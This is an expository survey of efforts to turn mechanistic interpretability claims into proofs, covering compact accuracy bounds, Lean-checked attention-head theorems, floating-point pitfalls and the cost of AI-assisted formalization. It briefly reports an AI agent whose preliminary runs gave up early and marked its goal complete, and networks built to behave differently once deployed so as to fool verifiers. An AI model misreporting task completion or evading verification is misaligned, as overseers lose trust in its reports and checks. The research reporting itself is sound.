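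The audit is weak evidence about how common this is, because its 30 papers were hand-picked and the coders saw little more than the abstracts. The two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases, which is only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.26). The number of papers that treated a score as causal support was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. When they coded ten papers in more depth, six discussed assumptions at least partially, including the papers by Wang and colleagues and by Makelov and colleagues. Finding that a paper has no dedicated section on assumptions therefore doesn't show that it states none.

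The proposed norm has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what evidence would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

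Lin and Liu would list these assumptions for Wang and colleagues' circuit: the circuit includes every route to the answer, patching activates no parallel circuit, and the logit difference measures the right thing. They acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate, and that some researchers will think it too early for formal requirements.

Following this norm takes far less work than formalization and would probably expose some of the same gaps. But a listed assumption can still be vague, even when it sounds precise. For example, a paper might list the assumption "patching activates no dormant pathway," but Makelov and colleagues and their critics disagree about what should count as a dormant pathway.

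### Likely outcomes

These verdicts are again inference.

The claim "This network carries out algorithm A" would usually have no fixed truth value until someone chooses the allowed maps. If any map is allowed, the claim is true whenever Sutter and colleagues' conditions hold, so it gives no information beyond the network's answers. Once the maps, the layer and the inputs are fixed, the claim becomes a numerical bound on the share of swaps that succeed. Testing every swap can settle whether the bound holds for a network as small as Geiger and colleagues' handmade one, but the number of swaps soon becomes too large to test them all.

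The claim that a network carries out *the* algorithm A is probably false for most small networks, by the tests that Méloux and colleagues used. Whether it is true for language models is an open question, because nobody can list the alternatives.

Negative claims are harder to prove. One map that meets a given standard proves that a network carries out an algorithm to that standard, but proving that it doesn't requires ruling out every allowed map, and a failed search doesn't do that. When the algorithm that copies its first input scored 50% in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, they blamed the size of their map, not the network.

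## Turning an explanation of a small network into a proof

Whether a network carries out an algorithm depends on which alignment maps one allows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this choice by proving a lower bound on the share of all possible inputs that a network answers correctly. The explanation of how the network works appears only in the proof, and a poor explanation makes the proof long or the bound low.

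### How the method works

The proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in this run.

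Because the argument holds for all weights, a false explanation can make the bound low but not false. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this approach can grade any causal explanation on accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it.

A program that always returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy needs no computation but guarantees nothing. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but uses no explanation. An explanation is useful if it leads to a bound well above 0 with far fewer operations than brute force. Such a bound covers the whole input set, whereas most solver certificates for circuits, and Ladner and Althoff's certified bounds for SAEs, cover only small regions around chosen inputs.

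### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The networks have one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The explanation has two steps. The QK half of the head makes it attend mostly to the largest number. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its relative attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets about 40 times as much attention as 57. The OV half then copies whatever number the head attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last token to the output barely matter.

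The first way to shorten the proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the input (10, 20, 50, 30), and suppose we want to prove that the network ranks 50 above 40. If we ignore position and multiply 40's logit minus 50's logit by the total of the unnormalized attention weights, we get a sum with one term per token:

F + g(10) + g(20)

Here F contains the terms for 50 and 30. The network ranks 50 above 40 if the sum is negative. This sum is the average of F + 2g(10) and F + 2g(20), which are the sums for the inputs (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). So if the network ranks 50 higher on both of those inputs, it must also do so on the original input.

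The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these, with a few cases for each. The program assumes the worst-case order of the tokens. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

Still shorter proofs bound the two halves of the head separately. Let w be the least attention that the largest number can get, given how far below it the others are. Let L be the smallest lead that copying the largest number gives to the right answer, and W the largest lead that any smaller number could give to a wrong one. Leaving out the small effects of position and the direct path, the network is certain to be right if

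wL > (1 − w)W

In these networks L is typically at least 7 and W around 43, so w must be above about 0.86. It is about 0.93 when the other three numbers are all 3 below the largest, but only about 0.80 when they are all 2 below. The program counts inputs with numbers this close as failures, although the network usually gets them right.

Worst cases calculated separately may also be unable to occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y ranges from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but the lowest contributions are 0 from the first part and −10 from the second, so adding them gives a bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. This change alone raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

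| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Bound attention and copying separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 31.6% | 2 million |

Brute force is still possible with four numbers, but with 20 it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than anyone could carry out. The three-number proof still works for 20 numbers, where it guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

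These proofs are about exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round, so the proofs do not fully cover the networks as they run. Gross and colleagues describe how to bound the difference but leave doing so for future work.

### What 102 proofs showed about understanding

The team wrote 102 versions of the program: brute force, the three-number check and 100 variants that bound the parts separately. To measure how much understanding each version uses, they counted its "unexplained dimensions", the values that the program has to look up because the explanation doesn't determine them. Brute force has about a billion, the three-number check about 16,000, and the shortest proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which means they used more understanding.

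They also gave worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of a network leaves out more of what the network does. Among proofs of the same type, though, a better explanation does give a better bound. Many of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of a number, and networks that fit this description more closely got higher bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. We therefore can't judge much about an explanation from a bound of 70% without knowing how much computation the proof took.

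### Why small errors add up

The description of attention is very nearly right. In a table of the attention scores for all pairs of tokens, one pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns, the remainder looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, whereas increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7.

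But they got the figure of 1.85 by multiplying out the matrices behind the table, a step that a short proof has to avoid. The remainder is a product of four matrices, and a proof that treats each matrix separately has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way.

| How the proof bounds the remainder | Largest change it must allow for |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
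| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the matrices | 2,732 |

An error of 43 could cancel the effect of one number being 6 larger than another. An error of 2,732 could cancel the effect of a difference of almost 400. The numbers only go up to 63, so a proof that has to allow for an error that large guarantees nothing.

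The actual errors partly cancel, as interference between random feature vectors does. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it includes a reason why they cancel.

### Two explanations of the same networks

The most direct evidence of what formalization reveals about interpretability claims comes from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). Two earlier papers had explained the same kind of network in different ways, and Wu and colleagues tried to turn the explanations into proofs.

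The networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine the elements of a group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The main example is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement with the same effect as applying both. There are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the networks in terms of matrices. Each rearrangement corresponds to a matrix, the neurons multiply the matrices for x and y, and the output layer computes the answer from the product. Stander and colleagues proposed a different account in 2024, in which a typical neuron detects whether the combined rearrangement moves a certain object to a certain place. If it doesn't, the neuron lowers the scores of all the answers that would.

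Both accounts leave something out:

- The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons multiply. Each neuron adds a number for x to a number for y and applies a ReLU, and how this produces a matrix product remains a black box.
- Stander and colleagues' account requires a neuron's two numbers to cancel if the object ends up in the right place. But it allows them to nearly cancel on other inputs too, and then the neuron would stay silent when it should vote. It also says little about the output weights and doesn't mention the constants that the network adds at the end.

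Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. A proof based on the matrix account would presumably still require running the neurons on every pair of inputs, which is brute force. For the other account, they wrote a program that assumes the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. The program could guarantee only 0% accuracy for each of the 100 networks they trained, although every network's actual accuracy was 100%.

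They then looked for the missing structure in the weights. They found that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For five objects, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges the vectors just as it rearranges the objects. The network has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors (b, b′), and all these neurons share another vector, a. Together they give a possible answer z the score

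−Σ (b · Rb′) ReLU(a · b − a · b′)

where R is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which means undoing x and y around z. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ changes nothing, so R leaves every vector where it is. The terms that would count most against the answer are then those where b and b′ are the same vector, but for them the ReLU is zero. This is roughly why the right answer gets the highest score.

The formula also makes a short proof possible. The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so a network that follows the formula exactly treats all 14,400 inputs alike, and one run is enough to check them all. The program builds this idealized network, computes the right answer's lead, and bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Every input where the lead is larger than this bound counts as correct.

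This program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The speedup would grow with the size of the group, because the computation required rises with the cube of the number of elements for brute force and with the square for the new proof.

For about half of the networks, the bound was 0%. The explanation assumes that every pair of vectors has a neuron and that all the neurons share the same a, but many of these networks broke one of those conditions. Wu and colleagues discovered these exceptions because the proofs failed. In the 55% of networks that met both conditions, the average bound was 91.7%.

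The observations behind both earlier accounts were true of all the networks, but the accounts lacked conditions on how the neurons fit together. These conditions are hidden assumptions in the sense used here. Wu and colleagues did write down a precise version of Stander and colleagues' account with stronger conditions, but the trained networks don't satisfy them closely. With added conditions, the new account holds for about half of the networks, and nobody has a complete explanation of the rest.

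Ordinary experiments had not exposed the gap. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with causal interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account cannot hold, the results again favored it.

But a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because someone has to translate the explanation into a program, and a poor translation can produce that bound even when the explanation is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong. Their explanation also has support beyond the proofs, because it solves a puzzle from *A Toy Model of Universality*, which is why the networks learn one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same dimension. The more common family needs only 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other.

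### The black box in modular addition

Modular addition is the field's standard example of a network that researchers understand, but the usual accounts also had a missing step. They described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, without saying how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, and found that the layer approximates an integral:

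∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve, with a height that depends on the input and a width that the weights determine.

This turns a question about the layer into a standard question about approximate integrals. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so one can bound the error from the widths and positions of the rectangles without running the network on all 3,481 possible inputs. In the main network, the proved bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%.

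Most of this difference arises because some parts of the curve have too many rectangles and neighbouring parts have too few, so the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know this but have no efficient way to include it in the proof. Any limit below 100% is informative by their standard, but it applies only to the layer's approximation and doesn't guarantee that the network answers correctly.

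### Proofs for a language model

All of these proofs required people to study a small network and write a program for it by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores how to automate this with crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but rebuild the activations of several layers from a single set of active entries. A general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

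The recipe goes through the model layer by layer. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the error bound after ten layers is about 10. The paper tested crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

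Part of the new error comes from entries that affect the same neuron at once, since a ReLU of a sum differs from a sum of ReLUs. The paper therefore trains crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest entry at each neuron preserved about 60% of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10% without it. So trying to write the proof produced a measure of what the crosscoder leaves unexplained, even though the proof doesn't yet work for the full model.

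### Testing the steps statistically

A bound on accuracy doesn't establish that the network follows the steps in the explanation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, address the steps directly, but they test their conditions on samples instead of proving them. They write the explanation as a program with as many steps as the network has parts. They also require two translations, one from the network's activations to the program's variables and one back. An explanation is valid with error ε if each of these conditions fails on at most a share ε of inputs:

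| | For each step alone | For all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The translated activations equal the program's variables | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Putting the program's values into the network leaves its answer unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The second column matters because errors can build up across steps. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the original evidence for the Fourier account of modular addition resembled only the first column.

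The main example is a transformer that solves 2-SAT problems, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula such as "(p or q) and (q or not r)" true. It is right on 99.76% of test formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. According to the explanation, the first block turns the text into a list of clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block test the possible assignments. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

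The first step matched the network on every test formula, which puts ε below 0.004% with 95% confidence. This bound depends on treating "p or q" and "q or p" as the same clause. If the order counts, ε rises to 85%. Ignoring it seems reasonable here, since the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second block.

For the second step, they compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one, in which each neuron responds to any of a few assignments, disagreed with the network's internal state on up to 31% of formulas, while a more complicated one based on decision trees disagreed on up to 18%. Yet the simpler description predicted the final answer better, with an error of at most 0.3% compared with 1.3%. Which description is more faithful therefore depends on whether it is judged by the network's internal state or by its final answer.

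Their test of modular addition depends even more on a definition. They first treated two intermediate states as equal whenever the later steps would give the same result, and the Fourier account matched perfectly. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place and compared those, ε was 100%. The claim that this step matches the network is therefore neither true nor false until "match" is defined.

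These tests take much less work than proofs, and people can use them on networks with too many inputs to list. But like sampled tests of circuits, they guarantee nothing about a particular input. Palumbo and colleagues consider their conditions necessary but possibly not sufficient.

### Does proof ask too much?

A network's weights contain noise left over from training, which need not have a simple explanation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short account of why errors don't build up across layers. If so, we could understand everything worth understanding about a network and still fail to prove a useful bound.

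The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, makes the same objection more generally. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, mathematicians believe that the digits of π behave as if they were random, but have considered a proof out of reach.

The Center's alternative, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed in 2022, is to assume no structure unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes their basic principle as a presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are related. This produces an estimate that later arguments can change, not a guaranteed bound.

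Twin primes, an example mentioned in the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, show how this works. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If we assume that n and n + 2 are prime independently, both are prime about once in 191 numbers. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Taking divisibility by 3 into account then lowers it to about one in 127. We correct the estimate with each new argument and treat whatever we haven't considered as unrelated.

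For a neural network, the presumption would let us estimate noise by its typical size instead of its worst case. In the earlier example of a hundred errors of 0.01, the estimated total would be about 0.1 instead of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest such estimates as a possible way around the problem of accumulated error.

Eric's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes the Center's later shift towards a more concrete goal, which is to predict a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible advantage with a network that gives a certain output only if three independent conditions hold. If each has a probability of one in a million, all three hold for about one in 10¹⁸ inputs, and one would need roughly that many samples to see the output. Someone who knows the network's structure can estimate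 each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reach this goal for untrained MLPs with random weights. They estimate a network's average output by approximating the distribution of activations in each layer, without running any inputs through the network. For wide enough networks, this is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and presents trained networks as the eventual goal.

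This approach also makes the large assumption that everything the arguments leave out is unrelated. If the three conditions in the example always hold together, the output occurs once in a million inputs, and the estimate of one in 10¹⁸ is too low by a factor of a trillion. A compact proof can't make this error, because overlooking a relationship can only lower the bound. An estimate can be wrong in either direction, and you couldn't tell from the calculation.

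Researchers also haven't settled on a definition of a good estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* explores the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, but leaves open how to formalize it. The success with random networks also doesn't test the presumption for trained ones. The weights start out independent because a random number generator chooses each one separately, but training then adjusts them all together to reduce the same loss.

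## A theorem about attention heads, checked in Lean

A theorem about an architecture covers every possible setting of the weights, not just those of one trained network. Viswanathan and colleagues' work on head complexity appears to be the only case so far in which an interpretability observation led to a question that a machine-checked theorem then answered. Other Lean proofs in the field, such as those of Ladner and Althoff, support a method rather than answer such a question.

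The observation came from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. A linear probe could barely read parity (whether a number is odd or even) from the output of any single head, but it could read parity almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. Viswanathan and colleagues asked whether the architecture itself prevents a single head from representing parity. Their formal question is:

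How many heads does one attention layer need to represent a yes-or-no function f of n bits exactly?

The model's input is n bits followed by a fixed query token. The vector at each position is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Each head attends from the query token to all positions, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. A linear readout turns the sum into a score, and the answer is yes if the score is above a threshold. The heads exactly represent f if the answer is right for all 2ⁿ inputs.

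### Each head contributes a ratio

A function g of a single bit x has only two values, so one can always write it as a straight line:

g(x) = g(0) + (g(1) − g(0))x

Because the query token is fixed, the weight that a head gives to position i, before normalization, depends only on the bit xᵢ. The number that the readout gets from position i also depends only on xᵢ, and so does the product of the two. Both are therefore linear in xᵢ. The head adds up these products and divides by the sum of the weights, so it contributes

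(b + A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ) / (d + C₁x₁ + … + Cₙxₙ)

to the score. The denominator is always positive, because attention weights are exponentials. With H heads, the score is a constant plus H such ratios.

The theorem also covers the reverse direction, from ratios to heads, which requires an extra condition. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector whichever position the bit is in, so it multiplies that position's weight by the same factor. The coefficients C₁ to Cₙ must therefore be all positive, all negative or all zero, and if they are all zero, the same condition applies to A₁ to Aₙ. This restricts how a function can be written as well as which functions are possible. The function x₁ − x₂ doesn't meet the condition when written this way, but on bits it equals (2x₁ − 2x₂)/(1 + x₁ + x₂), which does.

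### Two bits

With one head, the answer is yes if c + N/D > 0, where N and D are the numerator and denominator. Since D is positive, this is the same as cD + N > 0, and cD + N is linear in the bits. One head can therefore represent only linear threshold functions, whose answer is yes when a weighted sum of the bits exceeds some value. It can represent every such function, including AND, OR and majority.

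Parity of two bits is XOR, which isn't a linear threshold function. Every linear function L satisfies

L(0, 0) + L(1, 1) = L(0, 1) + L(1, 0)

For XOR, both terms on the right would have to be positive and neither term on the left could be, so the two sides can't be equal.

Two heads are enough. The construction in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR* uses one head to detect ones and another to detect zeros. A simple version lets the first contribute z/(1 + z), where z is the number of ones, and the second y/(1 + y), where y is the number of zeros:

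| Input | Head for ones | Head for zeros | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 or 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A threshold of 0.8 then gives the right answer every time.

### Why n bits need n heads

Suppose H heads compute the parity of n bits. Multiplying the score by all H denominators doesn't change its sign and gives a sum of products, each involving at most H of the bits. If H is smaller than n, every product leaves out at least one bit.

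*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) completes the proof by adding up this expression over all inputs, with a plus sign if the number of ones is even and a minus sign if it is odd. Flipping the bit that a product leaves out changes the sign but not the product, so the terms cancel and the total is zero. But if the score were right for every input, the odd inputs would contribute negative amounts and the even inputs nothing positive, so the total would be negative. The heads therefore can't compute parity unless H is at least n.

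Viswanathan and colleagues get this result from a more general one. For any function that depends only on the number of ones, the number of heads required equals the number of times the answer changes as the number of ones goes from 0 to n. Majority needs one head for any number of bits because its answer changes only once, while parity needs n heads because its answer changes at every step.

Clearing the denominators shows that H heads can represent f only if some polynomial of degree H or less has the right sign on every input. The smallest degree that works can be less than the number of heads needed. Viswanathan and colleagues give a function of ten bits for which degree two is enough but two heads are not.

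Viswanathan and colleagues checked all these results in Lean. The AI run that produced the main theorems took about nine and a half hours. A Lean expert compared the formal statements with the intended claims. Rajaraman and colleagues independently derived the same figure for parity by hand, using a slightly more general model. This makes the result less likely to depend on an accident of how Viswanathan and colleagues wrote their definitions.

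### What had to be fixed first

"One head cannot compute parity" is a theorem only under several conditions, and some matter much more than others:

- One layer. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, show that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity for inputs of any length. With enough layers, it doesn't need another head for each extra bit.
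- No MLP. Hsu notes in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) that a single head is enough if the network after it can become more complex as n grows.
- A fixed query token. Suppose the model instead reads its answer at the second bit's own position. A head can then give the first bit a score of 1 if the two bits differ and −1 if they match, and give its own position a score of −1. The first bit gets 88% of the attention if the bits differ and 50% if they match, so one head computes XOR.
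- Additive positions. This condition is harmless for parity, since Rajaraman and colleagues prove that n heads are still necessary if every combination of token and position has its own arbitrary vector.
- Unlimited width. This is also harmless. Rajaraman and colleagues show that any function k heads can represent requires vectors with at most 2k + 1 numbers.
- Exact representation. OR agrees with XOR on three of the four inputs, so a single head can get 75% of them right.

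### Back to the trained network

The modular addition network takes two numbers rather than a string of bits, but the two-bit proof still applies if "parity" means whether their sum is odd. Using one even and one odd number for each position gives four combinations, which form an XOR problem. The network's MLP doesn't matter here either, because the probe reads the heads' outputs directly. The theorem therefore explains why no linear probe could read this parity perfectly from one head.

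The theorem explains less about why the probes did so badly. A head that detects whether at least one of the numbers is odd would let a probe answer about 75% of cases correctly. If the actual probes scored well below that, the limit on a single head can't be the whole reason.

The theorem also doesn't show that a single head's inability to represent parity causes the network to spread it across heads. The network learned to add, which doesn't require it to report parity. Parity might become readable from the combined output because the heads carry different information about the two numbers. One could test this by training similar networks on functions that a single head can represent. If training spread those functions across heads too, the limit on a single head would be a poor explanation. Viswanathan and colleagues offer the theorem as a reference point for asking whether the architecture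 requires such a spread or training happened to find it.

### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Like the compact proofs for small networks, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Computers instead round each result to a floating-point number, which has a limited number of digits. Consider the formula

s − 2((s/2 + M) − M)

In exact arithmetic, this is zero for every s and M. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it can compute the XOR of two bits. If M = 8,388,608, the numbers the computer can represent from M to 2M are spaced 1 apart, so it rounds M + 0.5 down to M. When s is the sum of the two bits, the formula then gives their XOR, which is 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2.

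So a formula with only additions and multiplications by constants has computed a function that no linear formula can. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, cite a much stronger result, that floating-point networks without nonlinear activation functions can represent every floating-point function. They also prove that an attention layer can detect the order of most of its input tokens without positional information, which is impossible in exact arithmetic. The layer can do this because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions.

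The proof that parity needs n heads relies on exact cancellation, so it doesn't carry over to rounded arithmetic, and nobody appears to have proved a version that does. Rajaraman and colleagues show that weights with a limited number of digits are enough, but they still assume exact calculations with those weights. A trained network probably doesn't exploit rounding to compute parity with fewer than n heads, but the theorem can't rule it out.

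Rounding has already undermined other guarantees. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violated a network verifier's robustness claims. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and behave differently once deployed. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested.

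### TorchLean

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, describe a Lean library in which the choice of arithmetic is part of the statement. It represents a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication, ReLU and attention, each with an exact definition. Array shapes are part of the definitions too, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. Users can interpret the same graph with any of these:

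- exact real numbers
- intervals, which give bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs
- real numbers that are rounded after each operation
- a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic

George and colleagues prove that the last two agree for basic operations as long as no number becomes too large to represent. They also prove that their version of backpropagation, the method that computes gradients for training, gives the correct derivatives in exact arithmetic.

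The library can also check claims about particular networks. An outside program can propose bounds on a network's output, and a checker written in Lean accepts them only if they follow from the graph. A small linear classifier of handwritten digits was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker certified that 318 of those stay right if every pixel changes by up to 0.02. Of 30 robustness problems for a larger network, the checker certified 6, while an outside program found sufficient bounds for 13.

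For those 30 problems, however, the checker ran on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can't be reasoned about in Lean's logic. The bit-by-bit model avoids this problem but is very slow. In one experiment, a search that took 0.015 seconds in Python took about 1,212 seconds with the model. The proofs also don't cover code for graphics processors, which run most large networks. George and colleagues treat the claim that this code matches their definitions as an assumption to state and test.

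### What happens to claims about architectures

These claims are the easiest to formalize because their objects already have exact definitions. An attention layer is a formula, so nobody has to decide what counts as a feature or which sentences belong in the test set. The theorems on superposition also have exactly defined objects when they describe idealized networks.

Usually the claim stands with added conditions. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is another example, from program analysis. It studies which parts of a prompt affect a model's output, and proves in Lean that a part can do so, to first order, only through attention from later positions. Writing the Lean proofs made four of the paper's statements more precise. One needs the model's top-ranked token to be unique, another needs independent samples, and a third turned out not to need a rule for breaking ties.

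"To first order" means the theorem covers only very small changes to the vectors that represent the text. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a word about two billionths of its attention, even though replacing the word would reverse the output. This is possible because the word itself helps determine how much attention it gets. So a model that gives a word almost no attention hasn't necessarily ignored it. The theorem also fails for hybrid models, in which some layers move information between positions without attention.

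Such conditions make it hard to build up from single components to whole models. The head-count theorem project's funding proposal on Manifund includes plans to add MLPs and further layers, but says the results may not combine cleanly.

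## What formalization costs and what a checked proof leaves open

The attention-head project roughly shows where the work of formalizing a result now lies. Viswanathan and colleagues put considerable effort into specifying the question and the model before an AI agent started work. The agent then took 9 hours and 38 minutes to find the main results and prove them informally, and 22 minutes to produce a first Lean version. Afterwards, people chose which theorems to keep, compared the Lean statements with the intended claims, and reorganized the code. The agent's times include idle time but exclude preliminary runs in which it gave up early and marked its goal as complete.

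Formalization therefore requires writing the exact statement, proving it, and checking that it means what its author intended. AI systems have reduced the work of proving far more than the work of writing or checking statements. They can also draft and review statements, but no program can automatically reject a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning the way Lean rejects a wrong proof.

### What AI systems charge for proofs

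Two of the projects that checked published papers recorded their costs. The prices below are list prices for the tokens the models read and wrote.

| Project | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Garg's *EconCSLib*, up to 5 June 2026 | 13 finished papers and about 5 in progress | $16,416 in total |
| She and Wang's example papers | Four short papers, 71 to 82 minutes each | $9.85 to $14.74 each |
| She and Wang's published papers | 5, 12 and 6 results, in 130, 171 and 154 minutes | $36.36, $65.24 and $36.37 |

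Garg's total comes to about $1,300 a paper counting only the finished ones, or about $900 counting all 18. He didn't pay this himself, because the tokens came with a subscription that normally costs $200 a month. He often used a faster mode, which would have roughly doubled the price. About two thirds of the total was for rereading text the model had already processed.

For She and Wang, formalizing three published papers cost about $6 per result. One probable reason the price was lower than Garg's is that their agents follow the paper's proof and leave the theorems it cites as named hypotheses. Garg's agents also built a shared library of background results.

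Prices are falling quickly. Checking a test paper with three results cost about $68 with an early version of She and Wang's kit. A redesign that gave some of the work to cheaper models cut this to about $16, and newer models and a later version of the kit cut it to about $4. All of these runs gave the right verdicts.

Writing statements by hand is much slower. Browning and colleagues spent ten months on their 50 statements from the *Annals of Mathematics*. Outside teams using AI then proved 40 of them in less than seven weeks. Nobody controlled how much computing these teams used, so we can't tell what the proofs cost. How hard a theorem was to state was also a poor predictor of how hard it was to prove. The teams proved all 11 theorems in the second-easiest category for stating, but only 28 of the 36 in the easiest.

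The third kind of work, human review of the formal statements, has mostly not been done. By July 2026, Garg had 20 finished papers with 704 statements, and human reviewers had looked at 10 of the statements, all from one paper. He calls this step the key bottleneck. He also admits that he can't easily tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, matches what he means by it. A reader commented on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized."

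Garg uses two language models instead of human reviewers. One translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and the other compares the translation with the original. This is a sensible check, but he warns that the reviewing models may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the Lean code.

### Long proofs and short statements

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length. A post on Computational Complexity suggests that this factor is very large in complexity theory, and a commenter reports factors of around 1,000 for AI-assisted proofs about Turing machines.

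The factor depends heavily on what one counts. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* puts Anthropic's Fermat formalization at 13 million lines. The two 1995 papers that completed the human proof are about 130 pages long, or perhaps 5,000 lines, so the factor would be about 2,500. But those papers rely on a large literature, much of which the formalization had to include.

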